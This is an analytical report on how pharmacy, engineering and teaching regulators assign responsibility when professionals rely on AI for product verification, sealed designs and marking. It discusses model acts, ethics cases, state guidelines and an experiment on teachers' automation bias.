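The requirement to repeat the test after a software upgrade suits AI better, since a new version of a model can fail on products that the old version recognised. But if a company updated its model every month, the pharmacy would have to audit 2,500 verifications each month, which could easily take more pharmacist time than the machine saved. Unlike technicians, the machine is not continually audited between upgrades, so a pharmacy could be slow to notice that a manufacturer's new packaging was causing errors.

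### Other states and NABP's model language

Other states have not all made the same choice. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services wrote in 2019, while preparing a rule on automated verification, that Minnesota did not allow it. In a 2026 comparison with its neighbours, Wisconsin found that the pharmacy laws of Illinois, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota do not appear to address the final check specifically, so Minnesota's present position on machines is unclear. The lack of a rule on the final check doesn't permit a machine to make it if other provisions reserve dispensing for pharmacists.

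A more common reform still requires a pharmacist but lets them work from another building. One of the Louisiana Board of Pharmacy's *Regulatory Proposals* (2026) would add final product verification to the services a pharmacy may perform remotely. Wisconsin passed a law in April 2026 that removed the list of places where a pharmacy may operate without a pharmacist present. Iowa requires a pharmacist to be on site at such a pharmacy for at least 16 hours a month, and Michigan requires supervision by video.

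Remote checking is relevant to AI because it can leave the pharmacist with only an image to judge. In April 2026 the agenda of Wisconsin's pharmacy board included an arrangement in which a technician prepares sterile drugs and a pharmacist elsewhere verifies them from photographs. The national standard for sterile preparations requires a visual inspection for particles, discoloration, leaks and cracks, and the board's consultant asked whether photographs could meet that requirement. An AI limited to those photographs shouldn't make the check unless they can, and if they can, the pharmacist has less of an advantage over software because both would be judging the same pictures.

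Pharmacy boards seem more worried about remote product verification than about AI. When NABP (2026) surveyed them about technology that existing rules may not cover, 60% of respondents named remote verification as a key concern and 20% named AI.

NABP's 2026 model act doesn't mention AI either, but two of its provisions are relevant. Under one, a board "shall not require express permission for the implementation of new technology" if no other law prohibits the technology and the pharmacy meets the standard of care. A pharmacy in a state that adopted this provision could install AI to flag drug interactions or suggest products without asking the board. Wisconsin is much stricter about automated verification, requiring the machine to pass a test before anyone relies on it.

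The other provision lets a pharmacist delegate "any task to any individual" who is supervised and has the education, training and experience to do it safely. Software is not an individual in the ordinary sense and has no education, so the provision is a poor basis for handing the final check to AI. A company wanting to do so would have a better chance with the act's waiver clause, which lets a board set aside a pharmacy law or rule when that is in the public's best interest. But the act's flexible standard-of-care approach is meant for clinical and non-dispensing work, which suggests that NABP still expects detailed rules for dispensing.

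NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2026) recommended adding the same sentences on technology and waivers to NABP's older, fuller model act. NABP's task forces make recommendations between August and November for publication the following summer, according to its *Model Pharmacy Acts/Rules*. On that timetable, model language from a task force working on AI this autumn would come out in the summer of 2027.

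### How NABP suggests assigning fault

NABP has published two decision trees to help boards decide who is to blame when something goes wrong in a pharmacy. Both follow what NABP calls a "just culture" approach, which looks for causes in the workplace as well as in the individual. They are advisory, and most of their outcomes begin with "consider".

NABP's *Board of Pharmacy Action Decision Tree* (2025) deals with errors in patients' care. For a pharmacist or technician, the board works through these questions:

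- Did the person intend to harm the patient?
- Did they conceal the error or falsify records?
- Did they disregard a substantial risk or take one consciously?
- Did the working environment or the pharmacy's owner contribute significantly?
- Has the person made similar or serious errors before, and did an employer or board respond to a similar one?
- Could a reasonably prudent colleague have done the same in similar circumstances?

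The answers lead to one of four categories. Conduct with bad intent may lead to revocation and a referral to the police. Reckless conduct may lead to revocation, suspension or probation. For at-risk conduct, the suggested sanctions range from a warning to probation. For human error, the board should consider no action or non-disciplinary action. In just-culture thinking generally, at-risk conduct is a shortcut whose danger the person has stopped noticing, and much automation bias fits that description.

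### A wrong match on a busy shift

In the inhaler example, AI software could match the prescription to a product instead of a technician. If it selected mometasone alone and a pharmacist with a long queue approved the match, the patient would go home without the second drug.

Nobody would accuse this pharmacist of intending harm, and concealment becomes an issue only if she changes the record afterwards. Whether she disregarded a risk is harder to judge and depends on what she did at the screen. If she compared the two names and overlooked the second ingredient, she made a mistake but did not knowingly take a risk. If she had stopped opening the original prescriptions because the software was nearly always right, a board could reasonably conclude that she disregarded a risk. The board might learn which happened from her own account or from a log of how long each prescription was open.

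The busy shift counts in her favour. NABP suggests treating such circumstances as possible mitigation and interviewing the pharmacy's owner about them, but the board still has to assess her own conduct. If the software had made the same mistake the week before and her employer had retrained her, the busy shift would be a much weaker excuse.

Much then depends on whether a prudent colleague could have done the same, and the word "could" makes that test lenient. Two product names that share their first ingredient are easy to confuse, and a careful pharmacist who checks hundreds of correct matches will sometimes miss a wrong one. Experiments with pharmacists can help show how often this happens. It counts against her that the pharmacist in the real case caught the error, which is the purpose of the check. A board would probably treat a single oversight as human error if she had actually compared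 the products. Approving matches without reading them looks like at-risk conduct at least, and reckless conduct if she knew the software confused combination inhalers.

If most pharmacists come to trust the software too much, this test could excuse their mistakes, because each can argue that many others could have made the same one. NABP's definition of the standard of care can avoid this problem because it refers to what a prudent and reasonable licensee would do, and a common habit can still be imprudent.

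The 2025 tree has separate questions for the owner, including whether the owner broke the state's rules on working conditions and whether it used prohibited quotas, performance metrics or measured wait times. Requiring a pharmacist to approve a fixed number of AI matches an hour could therefore count against the owner in a state that bans such quotas. Wisconsin adopted an emergency rule on pharmacy working conditions in February 2026 and sent a permanent version to its legislature in March.

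### When the pharmacy breaks a rule and nobody is hurt

NABP's *Board of Pharmacy Decision Tree* (2026) helps a board decide whether the pharmacist-in-charge, the owner or both should answer for a breach of pharmacy law. NABP's members had asked for help with this in a 2025 resolution. The resolution cited NABP's model act, which makes the two jointly responsible for compliance whether the owner is a sole proprietor or a corporation.

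Suppose a hospital pharmacy in Wisconsin upgrades the software on its verification machine and keeps using the machine without repeating the 2,500-item test. No patient receives a wrong drug, so there is no error in care to classify under the 2025 tree, but the pharmacy has broken a binding rule. The board would ask whether the pharmacist-in-charge knowingly took a substantial risk, whether the workplace contributed, and whether a prudent pharmacist could have done the same. If she knew about the upgrade and skipped the test to save time, she is probably responsible. If the hospital's technical staff installed it overnight without telling the pharmacy, the owner's conduct looks worse than hers. Both would be at fault if she asked for time to run the test, the hospital refused, and she kept the machine running.

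Neither tree has a branch for the company that wrote the software, though a defect in its product might count as one of the workplace circumstances that mitigate a pharmacist's fault. If a patient sued the company, the company might argue that the pharmacist was a "learned intermediary", a professional whom a manufacturer may warn in place of the patient.

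## The engineer's seal and the duty of responsible charge

Engineering boards expect a licensee to stay much closer to the work than a pharmacist in a Wisconsin hospital, who can be responsible for a machine's check without looking at any of the packages it approves. An engineer marks finished documents with a seal, usually a stamp or digital image showing the engineer's name and licence number. The seal certifies that the engineer was in responsible charge, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work from conception to completion. The seal doesn't guarantee that the design is free of mistakes, and the engineer may have left all the drawing to others.

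North Carolina's administrative code, which has the force of law, forbids licensees to sign or seal any document unless they were in responsible charge of the work, as the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) points out in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who seals a drawing without having been in responsible charge therefore breaks the rule, even if the drawing is correct.

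Contractors, building officials and clients rely on the seal because few of them could redo the calculations, but it is easy to copy. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) is the association of the American boards that license engineers and surveyors. In its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the council's law enforcement committee describes a rise in complaints about freelance websites, where contractors had put engineers' names and seals on work those engineers knew nothing about.

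Digital signatures are harder to misuse. According to NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the council's model rules require a signature that is unique to the engineer, is under the engineer's sole control, can be verified by others, and becomes invalid if anyone changes the document. A firm that let software sign each drawing at the end of an automated process would have trouble meeting the sole-control requirement.

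### Why checking finished drawings is not enough

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which engineers join by choice, includes its definition of responsible charge in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Under this definition, an engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the others who make them. Someone who reviews completed drawings without having been involved in the design does not meet the definition.

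Responsible charge requires more than a final sign-off. Under FSMB's policy, a physician may follow an AI tool's finished recommendation if she can justify doing so. A pharmacist normally sees an order only after the physician has written it. But an engineer fails NSPE's test if she seals a complete set of drawings that she took no part in designing, even if she checked every dimension and found nothing wrong.

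The strictness makes sense because drawings leave out much of the reasoning behind a design. A finished plan shows the size of a beam but often not the load the designer assumed, the soil report he used or the alternatives he rejected. Missing items are particularly hard to spot. An engineer who helped set the requirements knows that the plan should include a relief valve, but a reviewer who sees only the plan may not think to look for one. The definition also rules out "plan stamping", in which an engineer seals a stranger's drawings for a fee.

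Outsiders often find mistakes that a designer has stopped noticing, and NSPE's definition does not prevent an engineer from asking for an outside review. But under it, the reviewer cannot take the place of the engineer in charge.

Generative design, in which software produces many designs that satisfy an engineer's goals and limits, makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose an engineer specifies a footbridge's span, loads, type of steel and maximum sag. She chooses one of the 400 trusses the software returns, but the software determined the position of each steel member, which would ordinarily be an engineering decision.

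NSPE's definition doesn't clearly cover this case. If the software is only a tool, the engineer must make all those decisions her own, which is a lot of work for a truss with a few hundred members. If the software resembles a junior colleague, directing it may be enough. But a junior colleague can usually explain why a diagonal is there, and a generative program may have no explanation except that the design scored well. The engineer would have a much better claim to responsible charge if she worked out how the chosen truss carries its load, and changed the limits and ran the program again when the results looked wrong. Just picking the cheapest of the 400 is closer to the late review that NSPE rejects.

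### From computer drafting to point-and-click design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. Like a medical society's ethics opinions, they cannot by themselves result in anyone losing a licence, but they show how engineers' thinking about software has developed.

Case 90-6 concerned whether an engineer may seal documents prepared with a computer-aided drafting and design system. The ethics board found this ethical, whether the engineer had used the system personally or other engineers had used it under his or her direction and control. The board regarded plain computer drafting as a better way to draw. It was more worried about software that also helped with design, because an engineer without the right training might not know the software's limits and might use it as "a crutch or substitute for judgement". The opinion named AI as the next step, almost 35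 years before the board had to deal with it.

In Case 98-3, an engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM. According to the advertisement, the disc made designing and costing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, and even someone who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking on "Highways". The engineer bought the disc and began offering design and construction services for facilities, despite having no experience with such work or with the software. The ethics board found this unethical. It said that technology must never replace engineering judgment, but that it was not rejecting computers in general.

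The two opinions address different failings. More training before taking the job would help an engineer who doesn't understand the work, but not one who understands it and loses control of it. Much like the CD-ROM, a chatbot that produces plausible specifications for almost anything can let an engineer take on work he doesn't understand, though it is also useful to people who know the field.

### Case 24-2: a careful report and careless plans

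The ethics board considered generative AI in Case 24-2. The case involves "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer who has strong technical skills but is less confident as a writer. A client wanted a report on an organic compound of concern as a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site A had observed for more than a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A's mentor, who used to review A's drafts, had recently retired.

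For the report, A entered the client's information into an open-source AI program that A did not know well, and got a draft after a few more prompts. A checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for the phrasing online in case the program had copied it, and changed some of the wording. A then sealed the report and sent it to the client, marked as a draft, without mentioning AI. The client said that the introduction was exceptionally polished, that the groundwater section needed small edits, and that the report read as if two people had written it.

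A took much less care over the plans. A had no experience with the AI-assisted drafting software, which was new to the market. The software generated the layouts and technical specifications, and A gave them a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and omitted safety features required by local regulations.

It was the client who caught these errors, which was lucky. Many clients hire an engineer precisely because they could not have done so.

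NSPE's ethics board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had verified the text thoroughly, much as an engineer would check an intern's draft, so the report remained under A's direction and control. Using AI to help with the writing was not deceptive in itself. But Engineer A had disclosed the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations.

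The ethics board's point about privacy is less convincing as a general rule. The board treated entering information into the "open-source interface" as equivalent to putting it in the public domain. But "open-source" means that the software's code is public, and an engineer can often run such software on an office computer without sending the client's data to anyone. The risk comes from sending confidential information to an outside service, whether or not that service is open-source.

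On the plans, the ethics board concluded that **using AI drafting tools was not unethical in itself, but A's misuse of them was**, because A had not maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and giving them to the client. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It also found that A had violated licensure law and therefore NSPE's code, which requires engineers to obey that law. A state licensing board would still have to decide for itself whether A broke the law, especially as the opinion includes a disclaimer that it does not attempt to address potential legal considerations.

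The ethics board's reasoning doesn't fit NSPE's own definition of responsible charge very well. Engineer A reviewed both the report and the plans after the software had produced them. The board accepted the report because the review was thorough, and criticised the plans mainly because the review was not. This suggests that a thorough review would have made the plans acceptable too, but under the definition the board quotes, a later review alone is never enough.

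According to the ethics board, an engineer who assigns a problem to an intern or an AI should first set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then question the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only when they meet her own and professional standards. An engineer who did all this would have done more than review finished work, even if the software drew every line. The board says little about how much direction she must give at the start, so it is unclear whether an engineer who types one general instruction and then checks the answer for a week has done enough.

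Finally, the ethics board concluded that A had **no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the use of AI** to the client unless their contract required it. Engineers should consider disclosure when AI has played a significant role. Earlier in its discussion, however, the board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's duty to give credit for engineering work. The formal conclusion presumably prevails, but a cautious engineer would tell the client anyway.

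New Mexico's medical board, by contrast, requires licensees to tell patients when AI is part of their care. Engineering clients are often companies or public bodies that can require disclosure in the contract, which patients can rarely do. But a contract term doesn't help the people who will later use the bridge or drink the water, because they have no contract with the engineer.

### What NCEES and the states have adopted

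NCEES included AI in the workshops at its August 2025 meeting in New Orleans, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). That same year, it adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. The statement makes licensees ultimately responsible for decisions and describes AI as a tool to assist professional judgment, not replace it. It requires licensees to oversee and validate "all critical processes", a phrase it doesn't define. It also urges member boards to write their own rules or guidelines.

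The statement has a section headed "Responsible Charge" but doesn't repeat NSPE's requirement that the engineer take part from conception. An engineer who received AI-generated plans and checked them independently could satisfy most of its wording. The omission is probably due to the statement's brevity, since state rules on responsible charge apply regardless.

The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees on 23 January 2026. In the covering letter, included in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the board explained that Idaho had not adopted the statement "into law or rule". It shared the statement because engineers and surveyors across the country were increasingly using AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and it expected more guidance or regulation. An Idaho engineer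 can't lose a licence merely for departing from the statement. But an engineer who received the letter and then sealed AI-generated plans without checking them would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned of the risk.

North Carolina's engineering board approved more detailed guidelines on 16 July 2025. They rest on existing rules, under which the engineer must have authority to change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final product, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. A licensee should use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and must keep direct control of what goes into the AI model. That seems to mean the data the engineer supplies for a project, because no engineer could verify all of a large language model's training data.

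| | Case 24-2 | NCEES statement | North Carolina guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | At least as much scrutiny as for human work | Independent checks before implementation | Review throughout the work, and the ability to reproduce the output without AI |
| Competence | Engineers work only in fields where they are qualified | No use of AI to practise outside one's competence | Competence from education and experience before using AI on a project |
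| Records | Citations of technical sources | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Calculations, inputs, outputs, assessments of the tool and validation procedures |
| Telling the client | Worth considering if AI's role is significant | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Legal force | A private society's opinion | A recommendation to boards and licensees | A board's guidance on binding rules |

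NCEES listed 96 motions in advance of its August 2026 annual meeting in Henderson, Nevada, and none named AI as its subject. Delegates could propose new motions during the meeting, but unless they adopted one on AI, the 2025 statement remains the council's position.

In one of the published motions, NCEES proposed wording for its model law under which a seal represents that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Read literally, this is weaker than responsible charge, because an engineer can control a document without having had any part in its design. NCEES probably didn't intend that change, as it presented the motion as a clarification. Under the procedure in force before the meeting, a drafting committee would have to bring any approved wording back for another vote, and the wording would have no legal force until a state adopted it.

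NCEES's committees have mostly treated AI as a matter for education. The law enforcement committee planned a webinar for June 2026 on the available technology and how board investigators might use it. The education committee suggested a course on using AI while maintaining responsible charge, and a "living AI databank" of what each state allows. The databank idea suggests that the committee expects state rules to differ enough for engineers to need a reference.

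### Can the engineer do it without the AI?

North Carolina's most demanding provision is that a licensee who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This doesn't require the engineer to repeat every calculation. Under a slightly softer later passage, the licensee should be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. None of the rules quoted in the guidelines contains this test, so the board would probably have to argue that an engineer who couldn't pass it was not in responsible charge.

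**A floor beam.** The test works well for a steel beam that spans 6 metres between two supports. Suppose the load, including the safety margin, is 20 kilonewtons on each metre, written *w*. The greatest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load tries to bend the beam, occurs in the middle:

*M* = *wL*²/8 = 20 × 6²/8 = 90 kilonewton-metres

*L* is the span. Suppose an AI tool recommends a steel section that can resist 95 kilonewton-metres, and that the floor stops the beam from buckling sideways. The beam is strong enough.

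The engineer must also check how far it sags. The everyday load is lower, say 14 kilonewtons per metre, and the formula for the sag is:

*d* = 5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*)

Here *E* is the stiffness of steel, 200 gigapascals, and *I* depends on the shape of the section. For the recommended section *I* is 3,410 cm⁴, so the beam would sag by about 35 millimetres. If the design limit is the span divided by 360, the most it is allowed to sag is 17 millimetres. The AI's beam wouldn't break, but it would sag twice as far as allowed, and the floor above it might crack or bounce.

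An engineer can do this with a calculator in a few minutes. She found the AI's mistake because she could work out the answer herself, even though she didn't reproduce its output. The test also excludes the engineer in Case 98-3, who bought software to do work he could not have done without it.

The test is much harder to interpret when AI replaces a long simulation, such as a nonlinear time-history analysis, which calculates moment by moment how an earthquake moves, bends and damages a building. An NCEES task force has proposed a definition of "significant structures", including hospitals with emergency surgery, and it lists this analysis among the advanced methods such structures may need.

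Suppose one analysis takes eight hours and an engineer wants to compare 2,000 versions of a hospital design. Analyzing them all on one computer would take about 22 months. She could instead analyze 200, train an AI model on the results, and have the model estimate the rest in seconds.

She can't reproduce any of these estimates by hand, but she couldn't reproduce the original simulation by hand either, and engineers have long used such software. North Carolina's wording requires her to be independent of AI but doesn't require her to work without a computer. If she still has the simulation program, she can reproduce any one of the model's estimates in eight hours, so she is "capable" of reproducing them all, although doing so for all 2,000 would make the model pointless.

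The engineer should run the full simulation on the version she intends to build. Checking a random sample would be a poor substitute, because the model's mistakes affect which version she chooses. If she picks the version with the smallest predicted sway, she is especially likely to pick one whose sway the model has underestimated. Mistakes about the versions she rejects may cost the client money but won't endanger anyone in the hospital.

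The answer changes if she bought the model from a software company and doesn't have the simulation behind it. She could still estimate the total sideways force by hand and reject a wildly wrong result, but she couldn't reproduce the detailed output. She may not use the model for work she seals under a literal reading of the guidelines, even if years of measurements show it predicts damage better than the simulation.

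That is a drawback, and it will grow if learned models become more accurate than the methods they replace. A better rule for such models might require the engineer to validate the result by a separate method suited to the risk. NCEES's "independent checks" are closer to this. But North Carolina's rule is easier to enforce, because an investigator can ask an engineer to show how she would get the answer without AI, whereas "independent checks" could mean many different things.

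### The sinking of Sleipner A

Even reproducing a result doesn't prove that it is right. The loss of the Sleipner A platform in Norway shows why, although it involved no AI. On 23 August 1991, crews in a fjord near Stavanger were letting water into the platform's concrete base to lower it before attaching the deck. A wall cracked, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke apart. The crew escaped, but the loss was about $700 million.

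The base consisted of tall, hollow cells side by side, with small triangular gaps between them. Seawater filled the gaps and pressed on the cell walls. The designers had calculated the forces in these walls by finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and works out the forces in each. Investigators found that the pieces around the gaps were too crude, so the program underestimated the shear, the force that tends to slice through a wall near its supports, by about 47%. The steel reinforcement in the same area was also poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it did.

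A rough hand calculation can expose an error of that size. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater presses on each square metre with about 650 kilonewtons. If a simplified strip of wall one metre high spans 4 metres, with an empty cell on the other side, the water pushes on it with 2,600 kilonewtons and each end must carry half, or 1,300. A program that underestimated that force by 47% would give about 690. The hand calculation ignores the curve of the walls and much else, but a gap that large should prompt an engineer to find out which figure is wrong before anyone pours concrete.

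Running the original program again on the same model would have given the same wrong answer, even if a colleague ran it. To catch a mistake in the first method, a check needs to use a different one. In the hospital example, if the engineer trained her AI model on simulations with a hidden error, the AI model would learn the error. Its estimate would then agree with the simulation she tested it against. She would have reproduced the output independently of any AI, as North Carolina requires, and the building could still be unsafe.

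Involvement from the beginning would not have been enough at Sleipner either, because the engineers who trusted the analysis were themselves designing the structure. A fresh reviewer might have noticed the poorly anchored steel on the drawings, even though a late review doesn't amount to responsible charge. When the engineers designed a replacement, they began with the hand methods they had used for similar platforms two decades earlier instead of waiting for new computer results.

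## Teachers' responsibility for marks and decisions made with AI

A teacher's mark is harder to prove wrong than an engineer's calculation of how far a beam will sag, because two competent teachers may honestly give the same essay different marks. The law has never regulated academic judgment as closely as engineers' drawings, and the rules on AI in schools are correspondingly looser.

Marking is an obvious use for AI because there is so much of it. Schwartz (2025), in *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, describes an English teacher, Heather Van Otterloo, who tires about halfway through a pile of essays and may then skip a comment or mark more leniently. In past years, the time marking took also limited how many writing assignments she gave.

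Other uses carry more risk for the pupil. Software can recommend a class, draft the individual education plan that lists a disabled pupil's support, or flag an essay as probably written by a chatbot. A teacher can correct a homework mark the next day, but a pupil placed in the wrong class may stay there for years, and a false accusation of cheating can lead to suspension.

### Most of the duties come from the employer

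In the United States, a state agency or board usually licenses teachers, while a school district employs them and sets most of the rules for their daily work. Recent legislation on AI mostly works through the district. By June 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states, and 11 of those bills had become law. Of the seven new laws the tracker describes, only Oklahoma's limits AI's role in marking.

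The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) took effect on 1 July. Under the act, AI may not be the "primary basis" for marking, discipline, placement, promotion or other high-stakes decisions. An educator or authorised school employee must review AI outputs before anyone uses them in teaching, feedback or assessment, and must keep final authority over them. School employees cannot pass their responsibility to the software or its vendor. The rule on discipline would cover a pupil accused of cheating, and special-education plans presumably count as high-stakes decisions.

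"Primary basis" is a vague test. If the AI suggests 14 out of 20, the mark arguably rests on the teacher's own judgment if she reads the essay and agrees, but probably not if she reads only the AI's comments. The register shows the same mark in both cases. The duty to review is clearer but may be too strict, since a chatbot tutor can hardly answer pupils directly if an adult must see its answers first.

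The act sets no penalty for teachers and does not mention their licences. Districts must adopt an AI policy before the 2027–28 school year and identify who approves and oversees the tools. A teacher who ignored the policy would therefore answer first to the district. The State Board of Education can make rules under the act, and could perhaps use them to link its requirements to teachers' licences.

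England's Department for Education relies on guidance. According to *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025), on the department's Education Hub blog, teachers may mark with AI if they check the results, and final responsibility "always rests with them and their school or college". The BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports that the department's training materials limit this to "low-stakes" marking such as quizzes and homework. Schools may also set their own rules on AI. Because the guidance names both the teacher and the school, it is unclear who should be held responsible if the school buys a poor tool and tells its staff to use it. The agency that can ban teachers in England deals with serious misconduct, which is unlikely to cover one carelessly checked quiz.

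In Ontario, by contrast, a licensing body has set duties broad enough to cover AI. The Ontario College of Teachers (2026), which licenses and disciplines the province's teachers, expects them to use appropriate assessment and technology when responding to individual students. Teachers must also provide every accommodation in a student's individual education plan. If an AI summary of the plan left out a student's extra time in tests, the teacher would still have to allow that time. But neither duty was written for AI, so the College would have to argue that returning AI marks without checking them was not appropriate assessment.

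The Ontario College of Teachers also publishes professional advisories, which apply to all its members. *College's new professional advisory on addressing hate and discrimination* describes these advisories as "intended to inform professional judgment and practice". An advisory on AI would therefore be more like a medical board's guideline than a binding rule.

Ontario's school boards employ teachers but do not license them. The York Region District School Board's framework, summarised in its *Educator AI Guidelines*, covers the AI systems the board has approved for education and administration. Teachers' unions also give advice, but they cannot suspend a licence. ETFO Voice's *A Members' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the union for Ontario's elementary teachers, recommends that assessment and reporting "remain a human process".

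None of these texts contains a licensing rule specific to AI. A regulator could still bring a case against a teacher who misuses AI under a general ground such as unprofessional conduct or incompetence, but the head teacher will probably raise the problem with the teacher long before the regulator does.

### Should the teacher have the final word?

The Ontario Teachers' Federation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Ontario Education* (2026) bases professional judgment on what teachers know of their students' lives, and on conversations and observations as well as written work. The federation fears that generative AI will erode this judgment. Physicians make a similar argument about knowing their patients. The federation's argument is strong for decisions about placement and special education, which depend partly on a student's circumstances.

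The argument is weaker for marks. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) quotes a Greek teacher who asked how to mark a child who would have to marry at 12 if the school held her back. Software given only her test paper would not have this information. But other people rely on a mark to learn what a pupil has learned, and a teacher who raises it to protect her is using it for something else, however good the reason. It would be more honest to mark the paper accurately and let the teacher argue against holding her back.

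### Laws that require a human teacher

California's AB 2148, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 June 2026, requires a public school employee or contractor to be a "natural person". The whole section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), is a few lines long and does not mention marking, so a school with a human teacher in every classroom would comply even if software marked every essay.

The bill was originally much broader. The Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes a March version that would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring educators to use educational technology, or from disciplining them based on AI-generated information. Legislators narrowed the bill because of concerns about how it would work in practice, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). The cuts removed the proposed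 right to refuse a tool, which was relevant to responsibility because it is fairer to blame teachers for a program's mistakes if they chose to use it.

California and Illinois have similar laws for community colleges. California's AB 2370 of 2024 requires qualified people to teach the colleges' courses, although *California Bars AI From Replacing College Instructors* found no sign that anyone had proposed to replace instructors with AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Use of artificial intelligence in instruction* bars a college from using AI instead of a faculty member as "the sole source of instruction", but faculty may still use AI to supplement a course.

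These laws might not stop a school from handing most academic decisions to software. Unbound Academy applied to open a charter school in Pennsylvania where AI would direct core lessons for two hours or less a day and human "guides" would support the pupils. The state refused. Government Technology reports that a legislator then proposed banning AI as the primary instructor in charter schools. A school could satisfy a natural-person rule by employing the guides, but the proposed ban would still limit what the AI does.

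### Why families can rarely sue over bad teaching

American courts have mostly refused to let pupils sue for educational malpractice, the equivalent of the claim a patient can bring after being injured by a careless physician. Funston (1981), in *Educational Malpractice*, called the pupils' claim "a cause of action in search of a theory".

In the leading case, from California, Peter W. had spent 12 years in San Francisco's public schools and graduated at 18 with the reading ability of a fifth grader (usually aged 10 or 11). He alleged that the schools had carelessly overlooked his reading disability and promoted him knowing that he had not learned what he needed. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the appeal court had to assume that the facts he alleged were true.

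The plaintiff lost in *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified Sch. Dist.* (1976). Rattigan, writing for the court, accepted that schools should educate with care in the everyday sense, but found no legal duty whose breach could lead to damages. He reasoned that theories of teaching conflict, so courts have no agreed standard for judging a teacher. Whether a child learns to read also depends on physical, emotional, cultural and other influences outside the school's control, which makes it difficult to prove that bad teaching caused the failure. The court doubted that illiteracy was an injury under negligence law. It was even more concerned, in practical terms, that countless dissatisfied pupils and parents would sue, at a cost to schools and society "beyond calculation".

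The ruling left intact schools' duty to take reasonable care to keep pupils physically safe. Its reasons also apply poorly to some uses of AI. If software adds up the points on a mathematics test wrongly and the teacher approves the total, anyone can see the mistake without a theory of teaching, and its cause is clear. But the court wrote broadly about the "academic phases" of public education, and software that marks for thousands of pupils would increase the fear of mass claims.

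*In a Class Apart?* (Thompson, 2012) discusses Peter W. alongside *Hoffman v. Board of Education of City of New York*. In *Hoffman*, a school psychologist gave an intelligence test to a five-year-old boy with a serious speech defect. Because of his score, the school put him in a class for children with intellectual disabilities, and he stayed in such classes for more than a decade. A jury awarded him damages, but New York's highest court overturned the award in 1979. The school would probably have had the same protection if AI had scored the test. English law is less protective. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords allowed damages after an educational psychologist failed to recognise a girl's dyslexia.

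An American teacher's duty is enforced through discipline, employment and appeals by families, not suits for damages. Parents can ask the teacher or the school to reconsider a mark. Federal law also gives parents of a disabled child a hearing on the child's education plan, but against the district, not the teacher. These procedures can correct a decision but seldom compensate families for the harm it did, and they depend on the family noticing the mistake.

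South Carolina's H.B. 5253, which FutureEd still listed as a proposal in June, would go further by prohibiting AI from replacing licensed teachers in marking or core instruction and letting parents seek damages. A family might then need to show only that the school had broken the statute, so a court wouldn't have to define good teaching.

### Do teachers correct a wrong mark?

Teachers who mark with AI often say they check its work. One who took part in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared the tool to a new teaching assistant and said, "I still review and make final grading decisions." In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher explains why the tool no longer returns marks automatically. Its feedback had been accurate, but students were receiving it as the teacher's judgment when the teacher had not made that judgment.

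Goulas and colleagues tested how well such checking works. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list beside the exercise showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In one version four answers were correct, so the pupil deserved 8, and in the other one was correct, so the pupil deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI.

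When the suggested mark was three points too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. About half of the error therefore remained, even though the teachers could work out the correct mark by counting. After statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%, while the unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the remaining error was 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

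The label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these comparisons are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems more competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human marker's in both versions.

The suggested mark probably pulled the teachers' marks towards it, but the experiment can't show by how much because every teacher saw a suggestion and there was no comparison group. Some teachers may have weighed the answers differently, or given a weak pupil credit for trying. The clear answer list also makes the test unlike ordinary marking, where ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers rely on the AI either more or less.

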